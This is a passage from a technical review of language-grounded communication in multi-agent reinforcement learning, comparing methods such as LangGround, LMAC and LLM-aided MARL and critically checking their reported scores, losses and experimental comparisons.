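Du and colleagues also report that GLC's messages are closer to GPT-4's text than LangGround's. Their LangGround scores are the same as those that Li and colleagues published, down to the margins of error, except that the two Predator Prey rows have changed places. Here are the BLEU scores under both labellings:

| Task | GLC | LangGround, per Du and colleagues | LangGround, per Li and colleagues |
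|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, vision 1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Predator Prey, vision 0 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Urban Search and Rescue | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If the original labels are right, GLC's advantage almost disappears at vision 1 and grows to 0.20 at vision 0. GLC still scores higher in every row, so the swap doesn't reverse the conclusion.

It does suggest that Du and colleagues copied these scores from the earlier paper instead of measuring them again. In another test, on situations without language examples, their LangGround averages again match those of Li and colleagues, truncated to two decimal places. This matters because the two groups compared messages with different reference texts. Du and colleagues collected their own GPT-4 data, with 1,500 records for the rescue mission, while Li and colleagues had 2,550. A fair comparison would score both methods against the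 same reference texts.

GLC's score of 0.65 at vision 0 matches the one Du and colleagues give for the version with fixed weights. The version with the schedule produced shorter runs but scored 0.62. The gap is small, but the most readable system and the most efficient one seem to be slightly different.

The same experiments include a score for agents without any language training, which Li and colleagues had left out. These agents' cosine similarity to GPT-4's text was 0.06, and their BLEU score was 0.04. These low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because φ had not been trained to place its vectors near sentence embeddings.

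### Teaching agents to write and read

The language in GLC exists only in φ and the lookup. Researchers can also teach agents the words themselves, an idea older than large language models. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), a speaker alternated between playing a picture-guessing game and training to label images with their ordinary names. The agents still learned to play the game perfectly, and many of their symbols took on the meanings of the labels.

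Toquebiau and colleagues applied this approach to agents that move and act. The examples come from an "oracle", a hand-written function that converts any observation into a description. In the predator–prey task, the vocabulary is "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center". If an agent sees prey in the upper right of its view, the oracle produces "Prey North East". The other tasks add colours or the word "Gem".

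A language-augmented agent encodes its observation with a network that has memory. A module called the communication policy selects what to send and represents it as a vector of 16 numbers, which a decoder turns into words one at a time. Each agent then encodes the whole team's messages and combines the result with its own observation to choose an action.

The agents learn to write through a captioning loss. For an observation o and the oracle's words t₁ to t_K, it is

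L_capt = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | o, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct next word. Suppose the description is "Prey North", and the decoder gives "Prey" a probability of 0.8 and then "North" 0.5. The loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91. Raising the probability of "North" to 0.9 reduces it to 0.33.

They learn to read with a contrastive loss modelled on CLIP, a method for matching pictures with captions. One encoder turns the team's observations into a vector, and another does the same for the descriptions. Training raises the cosine similarity of each matching pair and lowers that of each mismatched pair. If a batch of two has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the matching pairs and 0.3 and 0.1 for the mismatched pairs, the loss is −0.9 − 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −1.3, where lower is better. As written, the formula treats two identical descriptions in a batch as a mismatch,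 and identical descriptions must be common with so few words.

The total loss adds these two to the usual actor and critic losses. Because the four can differ greatly in size, Toquebiau and colleagues divide each one by its value at the previous update. This keeps all four near 1, so nobody has to choose a weight for each task, unlike in GLC. The language losses also train the observation encoders, so learning to describe a scene can change how an agent acts in it.

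### Results on five tasks

Three of the tasks take place on a grid. In one, four agents hunt two wandering prey. In another, four agents gather gems that each take one, two or three agents to collect, depending on colour. In the third, Coordinated Placement, two agents look for landmarks of the same colour. The other two tasks use continuous positions. In one, two predators chase one prey. In the other, each of two agents has to reach a coloured landmark that only its partner knows, so the pair can't succeed without communicating.

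Over seven training runs per method, language-augmented agents finished with the best median performance on all five tasks and learned faster on three. They struggled most on Coordinated Placement, where they learned slowly at first and finished only slightly ahead of agents trained on reward alone. LangGround-style agents did no better on that task than agents that couldn't communicate.

A made-up example shows why captioning might keep words distinct where matching embeddings fails to. If the embeddings of "Red" and "Green" had a cosine similarity of 0.9, an agent that sent the vector for the wrong colour would have a LangGround loss of only 0.1. If a decoder gave the right colour a probability of 0.05, the captioning loss would be 3.0. Losses on different scales aren't directly comparable, but captioning makes the agent choose between the colours, while a vector halfway between them would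 have almost no embedding loss.

The messages averaged 1.19 tokens, where a token is one word. "Prey North" has two, so agents must often have sent one word or none. Four bits can identify any word in the largest vocabulary, so the average message took about 5 bits. The agents trained on reward alone sent two decimal numbers, which take 64 bits at ordinary precision.

Toquebiau and colleagues built their own LangGround-style agents, which had to fit each message into four numbers. The language-augmented agents used 16 numbers per message before the decoder produced words. Running the LangGround-style agents with 256 numbers, as in the original LangGround, would show how much of the failure came from the small vectors.

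### What language training adds without messages

Better performance could come from the messages or from what the network learns by describing things. Toquebiau and colleagues separated the two effects on an 18 by 18 predator–prey grid, again with seven runs per version.

Language training helped agents that sent no messages. It also helped when agents with and without the training both sent the oracle's perfect descriptions. The training can therefore help even when agents have something else to learn from.

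Agents that wrote their own messages performed about as well as those that sent the oracle's, so they had learned the language well enough for this task. Agents that sent raw observations did worse than any that communicated in words. A raw observation contains everything the agent sees, but by the task's description that is 77 numbers: two for its position and three colour values for each of 25 cells. The receiving agent has to work out which of them matter.

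Plots of the agents' internal vectors fit this account. In every run that Toquebiau and colleagues examined, the compass directions lay around a cluster for "Center", with "South East" between "South" and "East". The descriptions never state that these directions are neighbours, so the agents apparently learned this from both the shared words and moving around the grid.

### Whether a language model is needed

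Tasks like these don't need a language model. A short function supplied all the language at no cost per example, and it can describe every situation the agents encounter, including those missing from GPT-4's records. Li and colleagues note that examples for LangGround could come from rule-based agents or people.

The function works because someone had already decided what was worth reporting. That decision is easy in predator–prey, where the only useful information is the prey's location. In the rescue mission, an agent may need to say which bomb it will inspect next or ask a teammate for a cutter, so a rule for such messages has to include an approach to coordinating the team. GPT-4 supplied one without instructions. A rule also needs structured inputs, such as a list of visible objects and their positions, which a simulator provides but a robot's camera does not.

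None of these experiments directly compares text from a language model with messages from the rule-based oracle. Both the language-augmented agents and the LangGround-style agents learned from the oracle, so the results show only that producing words worked better than matching small vectors. A direct comparison would require training the same agents on the same task with each source.

### Policies that only need to understand

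A fixed vocabulary limits agents more in reading messages than in writing them. When Toquebiau and colleagues gave their trained predators hand-typed messages, the agents generally became more likely to move toward the announced prey. The effect was weak for "Prey West" because these agents already tended to go left. But a person has to use the agents' vocabulary, and a message like "it's up there by the wall" would contain words outside it.

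A language model suits this problem because it can produce many wordings of the same message. In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues used one to train agents that understand freely worded messages but never send any. Their short paper appeared in March 2026 in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

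A language model first generated varied phrasings of the messages a partner might send. Sentence-BERT, a much smaller network, turned each phrasing into an embedding. A variational autoencoder was then trained to compress these embeddings and rebuild them. This autoencoder adds a little randomness to the compressed vector during training, which encourages nearby vectors to have similar meanings. The compressed message had only 2 numbers in one task and 32 in the other.

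In the second stage, a scripted partner that sees the whole situation picks a message from a fixed set. The encoder compresses the message, and the learning agent receives the result alongside its own observation. The agent then trains with standard reinforcement learning. This stage doesn't use a large language model, although Sentence-BERT still has to process each message.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this on two single-player simulations. In Lunar Lander, the agent must land a spacecraft without entering danger zones that it can't see, and the partner tells it where they are. In Merge, the agent drives on a motorway while another vehicle joins, and the partner reports which side that vehicle is coming from. At test time, the partner used wordings that the agent had not seen in training.

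| Task | Score with messages | Score without messages | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | −3.36 | −7.40 | 0.466 |
| Merge | 18.17 | 13.98 | 0.312 |

Higher scores are better, and both differences are statistically significant. Cohen's d divides the difference in averages by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores with and without messages follow bell curves with equal spread, a d of 0.466 means a randomly chosen run with messages scores higher than a randomly chosen run without them about 63% of the time. The figure is about 59% for Merge. Messages helped on average, but other factors still strongly affected the outcome of each run.

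The comparison shows that the agents could extract useful information from unfamiliar wording, but not how much worse they did with it, because Srikanth and colleagues give no separate score for the original phrasings. They also didn't compare their encoder with a simpler one, such as a keyword search for "left" and "right". Their example of an urgent message is "don't turn left; a child just stepped out", and a good test would be whether two numbers are enough to distinguish it from "turn left".

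Only one agent learns in these experiments, and its partner is always correct. Srikanth and colleagues plan to add misleading messages and to try the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents would write to each other in ordinary language.

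## Message rules written as code by a language model

Toquebiau and colleagues' agents learned to describe prey from a hand-written function, which worked because a person had already decided what was worth reporting. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) leave that decision to a language model. In their method, LMAC, GPT-4.1 writes a short Python program that takes the agents' observations and computes a message for each agent. GPT-4.1 revises the program twice before the team starts training. The agents then learn and act without a language model.

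### The prompt and the first draft

The prompt describes the team's goal and explains what each number in the global state and in an agent's observation means. GPT-4.1 has to write a rule, as a program, that shares only what teammates need to reconstruct the global state and can't already infer. The program must not contain anything trainable. If it crashes, GPT-4.1 receives the error message and tries again. This happened an average of 2.25 times per design run.

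One test task is a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The team has an Overseer, which scouts, and ten Banelings, which attack by exploding. The team has to destroy one enemy, a Roach. The Overseer and the Roach start together at a random place. The Banelings start elsewhere and have to reach the Roach quickly and together. No unit observes its own absolute position.

The first draft for this task copies three numbers from the Overseer's observation: whether the Roach is visible, and how far it is from the Overseer along each axis. It adds 11 numbers that identify the sender, then appends all 14 to each Baneling's observation. Since the Overseer is the only sender, those 11 numbers never change and give the Banelings no information, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep messages compact.

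### The state-awareness indicator

Bae and colleagues use 5,000 recorded runs (trajectories) per task to find out what a draft leaves unclear. The runs come from teams partway through training with QMIX, a standard method in which agents do not communicate. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a network used only in training combines the estimates into a value for the team.

On these recordings they train a decoder, a network that estimates the global state from one agent's history and the message it receives. They then compare its estimates with the message and with zeros in the message's place. For each agent i, state quantity d and step t, the state-awareness indicator is

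χ = 1 if (ŝ − s)² ≤ α, and 0 otherwise

where s is the true value, ŝ is the estimate and α is a threshold. On most of the StarCraft maps α is 0.05. Suppose the Roach's horizontal position is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the message, the decoder estimates 0.2. The squared error is 0.16, so the indicator is 0. With the message it estimates 0.5, the squared error is 0.01 and the indicator is 1.

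This threshold is generous. An estimate passes if it is within √0.05, or about 0.22, of the true value, which is more than a fifth of the scale. A decoder that always answered 0.5 would pass whenever the true value lay between 0.28 and 0.72, which would happen 45% of the time if all positions were equally likely.

One sample of the results fits this calculation. Without messages, the Banelings listed there recovered the Overseer's vertical position in 37% to 39% of cases, no better than a constant guess might. With messages, they recovered it in 97% or 98% of cases. Recovery of the horizontal position improved much less, from 39% to 52% of cases without messages to 56% to 65% with them.

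The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the messages. The training loss that Bae and colleagues give for the decoder covers only estimates made with messages, so the decoder may perform worse without messages than a network trained without them.

### Two revisions

The first revision adds information that agents can't recover. The program averages the indicator over time for each agent and each state quantity to get a recovery success rate. GPT-4.1 reads these rates and its earlier code, suggests what is missing and writes a new draft.

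The second revision evens out what different agents know, using the variance of the indicator across agents. If a fraction p of the team recovers a quantity, the variance is p(1 − p). With eight of ten agents, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the team knows the quantity, and it is 0 when everyone or nobody does. Since a variance of 0 can mean that nobody knows the quantity, it makes sense to improve recovery first.

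In the Overseer task, the first draft gave the Banelings the Roach's position relative to the Overseer. This was only partly useful, because a Baneling that couldn't see the Overseer didn't know where to measure from. After the recovery rates revealed this gap, the second draft added the Overseer's relative position and recent history. Some Banelings still couldn't tell which teammates they were looking at, so the third draft added a fixed anchor point centred on the Overseer and the identities of the units that agents observe.

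An invented example shows why both additions matter. Suppose the Overseer is at the anchor, (0, 0), and reports the Roach at (2, 1) and Baneling 4 at (−6, 0). Baneling 7 sees a teammate 3 units to its west. If Baneling 7 knows that this teammate is Baneling 4, it can work out that its own position is (−3, 0) and that the Roach is 5 units east and 1 unit north of it. Without the identity, the teammate could be any of several Banelings, each implying a different position for Baneling 7.

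Agents receive the messages from all three drafts joined together, so each revision extends the message. Further revisions added little except length.

### Training the team to use the messages

Each agent passes its history and messages through an encoder, which compresses them into 20 numbers. The agent uses these to choose its action. QMIX trains the agents on reward, while three additional goals shape the encoder:

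- A decoder should be able to reconstruct the global state from the 20 numbers.
- It should also predict the state-awareness indicator, so that the agent has a signal of which parts of its estimate are reliable.
- Encoding the decoder's output again should give back the same 20 numbers, which discourages the encoder from keeping irrelevant detail.

The first two goals need the true global state, but only during training.

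### How much each part contributes

Bae and colleagues tested LMAC on four StarCraft maps that require communication, two food-gathering tasks on a grid, two football scenarios and three tasks from SMACv2, a more random set of StarCraft battles. They trained each method with five random seeds. LMAC did better than every other communication method on every task. On the four StarCraft maps and the grid tasks, it came close to QMIX agents that received the full global state while playing. These comparisons favour LMAC somewhat, because Bae and colleagues report its results with its best threshold but ran the other methods with default settings.

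On the four StarCraft maps, the average win rate was 68.5% with the first draft, 77.8% after the first revision and 82.9% after the second. The encoder's training mattered about as much as the revisions. With both revisions but without the re-encoding goal, the win rate was 66.5%, slightly below the 68.5% for the first draft with full training.

Another experiment separates the effect of the messages from that of the training method more clearly. Bae and colleagues kept LMAC's training but replaced GPT-4.1's messages with those of SMS and TarMAC, two older methods in which agents learn what to send.

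| Messages | Training method | Overseer map, win rate | Three-Baneling map, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's program | LMAC | 96.2% | 75.2% |
| SMS | LMAC | 59.0% | 23.5% |
| SMS | SMS | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| TarMAC | LMAC | 25.2% | 16.6% |
| TarMAC | TarMAC | 22.5% | 12.1% |

On the second map, three Banelings have to explode at the same moment, before a support unit can heal their target. LMAC's training improved the older methods by at most 4.5 percentage points, so most of LMAC's lead comes from what its messages contain. The experiments don't include a program written by a person, so they don't show that a language model has to write the message rules. A programmer who knew the game could also have thought of an anchor and unit identities.

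### Beating agents that see everything

SMACv2 changes the types and starting positions of the units in every battle, so a team can't memorise one plan. These are the win rates for teams of five from each of the game's three factions, with standard deviations:

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no communication | 61.7 ± 5.4 | 48.4 ± 4.3 | 34.8 ± 4.7 |
| FullComm, all observations shared | 18.4 ± 1.7 | 16.9 ± 3.1 | 6.8 ± 1.8 |
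| MAIC, learned messages | 63.8 ± 3.4 | 51.9 ± 2.4 | 38.6 ± 2.8 |
| QMIX with the full state | 64.8 ± 2.8 | 56.4 ± 2.3 | 40.1 ± 3.4 |
| LMAC | 67.9 ± 2.8 | 58.0 ± 4.0 | 42.2 ± 4.4 |

In three comparisons, LMAC led agents with the full state by 1.6 to 3.1 points. With five runs per method, none of these differences is statistically significant by a standard t-test, so it is safer to conclude that LMAC did about as well as those agents.

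The full state already contains everything that teammates can currently see, but agents still have to learn which information matters, as with the raw observations that Toquebiau and colleagues tested. This can hurt performance, as it did with FullComm. A Terran agent observes 82 numbers, and FullComm adds another 328 from its four teammates. Terran FullComm teams won less than a third as often as Terran QMIX teams that shared nothing.

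The full state is smaller, at 120 numbers for Terran, but an ordinary QMIX agent still has to learn from reward alone which of them to use. LMAC's agents get a selection of information and an encoder trained to summarise it. Bae and colleagues similarly argue that LMAC filters relevant features better than agents can from the raw state. Passing the full state, or FullComm's messages, through LMAC's encoder would test this explanation. If those agents matched LMAC, its advantage would come from the encoder and not from GPT-4.1's selection.

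### What LMAC requires

Like a hand-written oracle, LMAC needs observations whose numbers have known meanings, and Bae and colleagues leave image observations to future work. It also needs recorded trajectories and access to the true global state to judge drafts and train the encoder. A robot team would probably have to train in simulation or in a space with external tracking.

The recordings do not need to show skilled play. When Bae and colleagues used recordings of agents that acted at random, the win rate fell only from 96.2% to 95.7% on the Overseer map and from 75.2% to 74.3% on the three-Baneling map. Unlike LangGround, which imitates its recorded messages, LMAC uses its recordings only to check whether messages reveal the state, and random movement can be enough for that. Other recent language models and shorter prompts gave similar results.

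GPT-4.1 cost about $0.23 per design run and took less than two minutes to respond, while training the decoders took 27 minutes. The whole process took 8 hours 47 minutes on the Overseer map, slightly longer than the slower communication methods and about 50% longer than plain QMIX.

Moving the program from a simulator to separate robots could also take some work, because it receives every agent's observation in one array and delivers messages within the same step. LangGround's messages arrive one step later. The Overseer could compute its first message alone, since that message depends only on its own observation. But the required format allows a program to combine several agents' observations in one message, and robots would have to share those observations before they could compute it.

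### Readable code, numerical messages

An engineer can read LMAC's program and see exactly what each number in a message means. In the Overseer's first draft, for example, the first number is always the Roach's horizontal distance. LangGround's lookup can't guarantee such exact meanings. An engineer can also use LMAC's code to spot waste, such as the 11 constant numbers, or remove information the team shouldn't share.

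A person who joins the team still receives numbers. A template could easily turn these into sentences, for example by converting (2, 1) into "Roach 2 east, 1 north of the Overseer". The reverse is harder because LMAC's agents can't interpret a person's free-form sentence unless another program converts it into the numbers they expect. The code also doesn't show how a Baneling uses the messages it receives, because the encoder mixes each message with the agent's history.

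*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) cites LMAC when it says that the value of natural-language communication depends on bandwidth and delay. That concern applies less to LMAC than to agents that exchange sentences. At 32 bits per number, the Overseer's first message takes 448 bits, compared with 8,192 for one of LangGround's vectors, and no language model has to generate the message during play.

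### Other protocols designed by language models

LMAC scores a draft by how well agents can reconstruct the state, while the earlier *LERO* (2025) scores similar programs by how well the trained team performs. Wei, Shan and Li had OpenAI's o3-mini write a function that takes all the agents' observations and returns additional information for each one. They briefly trained teams with several versions of the function, then gave the model the results and the best code to improve on.

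In a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks, agents trained with one learning algorithm covered 24.0% of them using ordinary observations. They covered 29.3% with the model's function before this revision and 74.7% after. With another algorithm, the function raised coverage from 24.0% to 34.0%, and revision added nothing. Testing drafts through training measures what the designer ultimately wants, but each test requires a training run, and a good message can look useless if the team hasn't yet learned to use it.

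A program can also select who receives which messages. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studied ten simulated players who combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote and revised programs that select which past attempts to share with each player. The best programs from five searches led to 33% more discoveries on average than the best standard sharing rule, and the top one led to 37% more. One of these programs shared failed combinations with players who had both ingredients and might otherwise have wasted a turn trying them.

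Colas and colleagues then chose the contents of messages at random, keeping their timing, recipients and number the same. Among the better programs, average discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about as many as with no sharing. As in LMAC, the benefit came from matching the content to what agents knew. These programs need central access to every player's knowledge, which a team of separate robots may not have.

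Newer language models can write code for the agents' whole behaviour, including how they signal. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Human players often agree on conventions that give a hint extra meaning. A program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without a description of these conventions averaged 14.9 points when paired with a bot that follows them. A program it wrote with the description averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

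When paired with copies of themselves, however, the programs scored at most 21.9, while the trained networks scored more than 24. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of hints implies. Weaker language models also wrote worse programs.

Wireless devices that share a channel have a related problem, since they need signals to decide which of them transmits when. In *Resilient LLM-Empowered Semantic MAC Protocols via Zero-Shot Adaptation and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Kim, Park and colleagues had a language model generate the signals itself. Engineers could adapt the model to a new number of devices by editing its prompt, but it needed a lot of computation, so they trained a small network to imitate it. *LLM-Empowered Agentic MAC Protocols* (2025) argues that language models used without further training depend on specialised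 data and carefully written prompts, which limits their ability to discover fundamentally new protocols. LMAC's prompt likewise sets the goal of reconstructing the state, so GPT-4.1 only has to work out which observations help to do that.

A fixed program can't respond to an event that its author didn't foresee. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024) describes language-model agents that use short routines for frequent exchanges and return to ordinary language when a routine fails. LMAC's small networks can't fall back on ordinary language, so someone would have to revise the program and probably retrain the team.

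## Initial policies written or suggested by a language model

LMAC's program determines what agents send, but it gives them no guidance on how to act when training begins. A language model can also supply a rough first version of their behaviour, called a prior policy. Training then pulls the agents toward this policy while they learn from reward.

The prior can be a program that computes an action, which suits robots that move by applying continuous forces. It can also be a probability for each action on a short list. That form is useful when several conventions are equally good and a person cares which one the team picks.

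### Thirty robots and a letter of the alphabet

LLM-aided MARL (*LAMARL*; Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both a prior policy and a reward function for a team of robots. The task is shape assembly, in which identical robots with no assigned places must fill a target region, such as a letter of the alphabet, evenly and without colliding.

The simulated team has 30 disc-shaped robots, each of which senses its surroundings within 0.4 metres. Each robot's network takes in 190 numbers describing its own motion, up to six neighbours, one target cell and up to 80 other nearby cells of the region. It outputs a force along each of two axes. The robots send no messages, so they coordinate only through what they sense of one another.

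The user supplies a task description, a list of guiding questions and some ready-made functions, without which the language model rarely produced usable code. The model begins by listing the constraints that a robot may have to satisfy. For shape assembly, it listed entering the region, avoiding collisions, matching neighbours' motion and exploring unoccupied cells. It classed exploration as complex and the other three as basic, and it wrote one force for each basic constraint. The prior policy is their sum:

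a_prior = attraction to the region + repulsion from neighbours + velocity matching

If these forces are (0.6, 0.0), (−0.2, 0.3) and (0.0, −0.1), the prior action is (0.4, 0.2).

The reward function returns 1 when a robot has entered the region, avoided collisions and finished exploring, and 0 otherwise. The prior policy never steers a robot toward an empty corner, so the robot has to learn that from the reward. Finally, the language model checks both functions against its own lists and asks the user for changes if something is missing. In *AI-Generated Expert Data Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Cooperative Tasks*, Guo, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead have people screen the strategies that a language model proposes before turning them into a coded reward.

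### How the draft pulls on the learned action

Zhu and colleagues train the robots with MADDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. They changed its critic to take only one robot's observation and action, so that its input doesn't grow with the team. The actor would normally learn to choose the action a with the highest estimated return Q. In LLM-aided MARL, it maximises

Q − α(a − a_prior)²

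where α sets the strength of the pull toward the prior policy. To see the effect, suppose that the action is a single number and that Q = −(a − a*)², so the best action is a*. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

a = (a* + α a_prior) / (1 + α)

If a* is 1, the actor learns these actions:

| α | Prior action 0.4 | Prior action −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

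More training does not close the gap, because 0.70 is the maximum of the expression that the actor maximises. The remaining error is always α / (1 + α) times the prior's error, so a worse prior leaves a larger bias.

The pull toward the draft action also depends on how sharply Q distinguishes between actions. If Q = −k(a − a*)², the learned action is (k a* + α a_prior) / (k + α). Early in training the robots have rarely earned the all-or-nothing reward, so the critic's estimates barely differ between actions and k is small. With a* = 1, α = 1, a prior action of 0.4 and k = 0.1, the learned action is 0.45, close to the draft. Once the critic has learned more and k has risen to 10, the learned action is 0.95. A fixed α can give the robots sensible actions at the start and still let reward mostly determine their actions later, but the bias toward the draft never falls to zero.

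### Results in simulation and on real robots

Zhu and colleagues tested the robots on all 26 letters. They compared LLM-aided MARL with a hand-designed controller called Mean-shift, reinforcement learning from a reward written by a person, and an imitation method that inferred a reward from 1.5 million examples of Mean-shift's behaviour. Coverage is the share of the region's cells that the robots occupy. Unevenness measures how much the number of cells nearest to each robot varies, so lower is better.

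| Method | Coverage, 26 letters | Unevenness, "R" | Unevenness, "L" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-aided MARL | 0.584 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Hand-designed controller | 0.582 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Manual reward | 0.563 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Imitation | 0.541 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A coverage of 0.58 is closer to the maximum than it looks, because discs that don't overlap can cover at most π/4 of the region, or about 79%. This limit holds because the region has to be at least as large as 30 squares, each as wide as a robot's disc. LLM-aided MARL and the hand-designed controller differ in coverage by 0.002, which has no practical importance. Coverage varied by about 0.07 over the 300 time steps behind each average, but this variation doesn't show how much the results would change if Zhu and colleagues trained the team again.

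Matching the hand-designed mean-shift controller is still useful because LLM-aided MARL only needs a region with enough room for the robots. Mean-shift needs the robots' total area to equal the region's area, so an engineer has to adjust it for every new shape.

The comparison with the manual reward is harder to interpret. Neither the team trained with that reward nor the imitation team had a prior policy, so both lacked the penalty that pulls the actor toward a sensible initial policy. The manual reward is also very similar to the language model's. It returns 1 if a robot is inside the shape, avoids collisions and meets a condition that encourages exploration. The extra coverage may therefore come entirely from the prior policy.

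A result on the letter R also supports this reading. A team trained with the language model's reward but no prior policy settled at an unevenness of 0.15, slightly worse than the 0.13 reached with the manual reward. The numbers come from different experiments, so the gap may mean little, but they are no evidence that the language model's reward was better. Training a team with both the manual reward and the prior policy would help separate the effects of the reward and the policy. Running the prior policy on its own would show how much the robots gained by learning.

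Zhu and colleagues also tested all four methods on eight real wheeled robots that can move in any direction. LLM-aided MARL produced evenly spaced shapes without collisions, and Mean-shift did nearly as well, though its "B" was slightly uneven. The other two had trouble with complex shapes such as "R" and "T". Zhu and colleagues judged these formations by eye, so the trial shows that the learned policy works outside the simulator but not how much the methods differ in performance.

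### What "185.9%" means

Zhu and colleagues report that the prior policy improved sample efficiency by an average of 185.9%, but this figure is the ratio of training episodes without the prior to episodes with it. On the letter R, for example, unevenness settled after 1,360 episodes without the prior and 720 with it, a ratio of 188.9%. An average ratio of 1.859 means that training with the prior took about 46% fewer episodes, since 1 / 1.859 is 0.54, whereas an improvement of 185.9% would have meant 65% fewer.

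The ratio also compares the times the two teams took to reach different results. The team with the prior policy settled at an unevenness of 0.11 on "R", so it had probably reached the other team's 0.15 some time before episode 720. On "L" and "T", teams without the prior policy still collided and spread out poorly after 4,000 episodes. In this task, the prior policy improved the final behaviour as well as the speed of learning.

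### Fading the draft out

If α fell gradually to zero, the formula above would end at a*, and the draft's mistakes would no longer limit the result. Zhu and colleagues list their other training settings but give neither a value for α nor a schedule for lowering it. LLM-aided MARL had slightly lower coverage than Mean-shift on "L" and "T", which they attribute to the simple reward. A lasting pull toward a policy that never seeks out free cells could also contribute.

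*RLingua* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner for single robots, instead phases out actions taken from a controller that a language model writes for a robot arm. While gathering experience, the arm takes each action from the controller with probability p, which decays exponentially, and otherwise from the learning policy. The arm therefore often reaches states where it can earn reward early in training, and later mostly practises its own behaviour. The actor's loss also includes a squared imitation penalty with a separate weight. With both, the arm learned 12 simulated tasks that reward only success, while the same learning algorithm failed on all 12 without help.

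*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) also uses suggested actions to direct exploration. According to its theoretical analysis, learning still converges under this guidance.

Fading out the language model's influence can also hurt performance when the reward is a worse guide than the model's policy. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), an agent in a cybersecurity simulator learned from both a language model's policy and reward. As the language model's influence faded, the agent got worse, until it did no better than one trained without the language model. An agent that only copied the language model and then stopped learning outperformed both. The paper's explanation is that the simulator's reward favoured a different policy from the language model's.

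Shape assembly may be similar, since teams that learned from reward alone did worse there. But those teams started from scratch, and a team that already assembles letters well might keep improving after the pull disappears. Testing several schedules for α would show whether it does.

### Choosing between equally good conventions

A squared penalty is appropriate only if a compromise between two actions is also reasonable, which is not the case when a team has to agree on a convention. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but the average of these actions sends them down the middle. A prior that gives a probability to each option avoids this problem.

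Training can then penalise a policy π for differing from the prior p by subtracting λ KL(π ‖ p) from the return. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log[π(a) / p(a)], which is zero when the two are identical. For fixed values of Q, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

*Advantage Matching* (2026) explains that this optimum is unique and that a uniform prior turns the method into maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards an agent for choosing its actions more randomly. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) studies the same penalty in games, with a separate reference policy for each player.

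Suppose two robots earn 1 point when they pass each other and 0 when they block each other. A person has said that traffic keeps left in this building, so the language model's prior assigns probability 0.8 to left and 0.2 to right. At the start, each robot's partner goes left half the time. Q is then 0.5 for both options, so the exponentials cancel and each robot follows the prior.

Now each partner goes left 80% of the time, so Q is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. With λ = 0.25, the odds of going left are

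(0.8 / 0.2) × exp(0.6 / 0.25) ≈ 4 × 11 = 44 to 1

which is a probability of 0.98. Further rounds raise it to about 0.995. With an even prior, chance differences early in training would decide which side won, and a second team might learn to keep right. Each team would do well on its own, but a robot from one would block a robot from the other.

The prior overrides clear evidence only if λ is large. If a partner always keeps right, Q is 0 for left and 1 for right, and the robot goes left only 7% of the time. With λ = 2, it would go left 71% of the time and keep blocking its partner.

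### Learning from an instruction

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduced this use of language models for teams. A person writes an instruction describing how the team should coordinate. A language model takes this instruction and a short description of what an agent has just observed, and its outputs give the prior p over the agent's next action.

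Hu and Sadigh built two versions of their method, which they call instructRL. In instructQ, an agent with history h picks

a = argmax [ Q(h, a) + λ log p(a | h) ]

apart from occasional random exploration. After each step, training moves Q(h, a) toward r + γQ(h′, a′), where h′ is the new history and a′ is the action that the same rule picks next. The other version, instructPPO, adds the divergence to the usual policy loss:

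Σₜ [ −Aₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + λ KL(π ‖ p) ]

Here Aₜ is the advantage, the amount by which an action's estimated return exceeds the average for that situation.

In instructQ, the prior influences which action the agent takes but does not enter the recorded reward. If two conventions have equal Q-values, even a small λ is enough to choose between them, and the team loses nothing. The squared penalty in shape assembly, by contrast, shifts the action wherever the prior is wrong.

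A small game called Say-Select shows how the instruction and the reward both affect what the players learn. Five balls are each worth +1 or −1 point, and only Alice can see their values. She says a number, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. A ball that Bob has picked up goes back on the table with a value of −1. Ordinary Q-learning finds perfect strategies, but they often use arbitrary codes in which "3" might mean ball 5.

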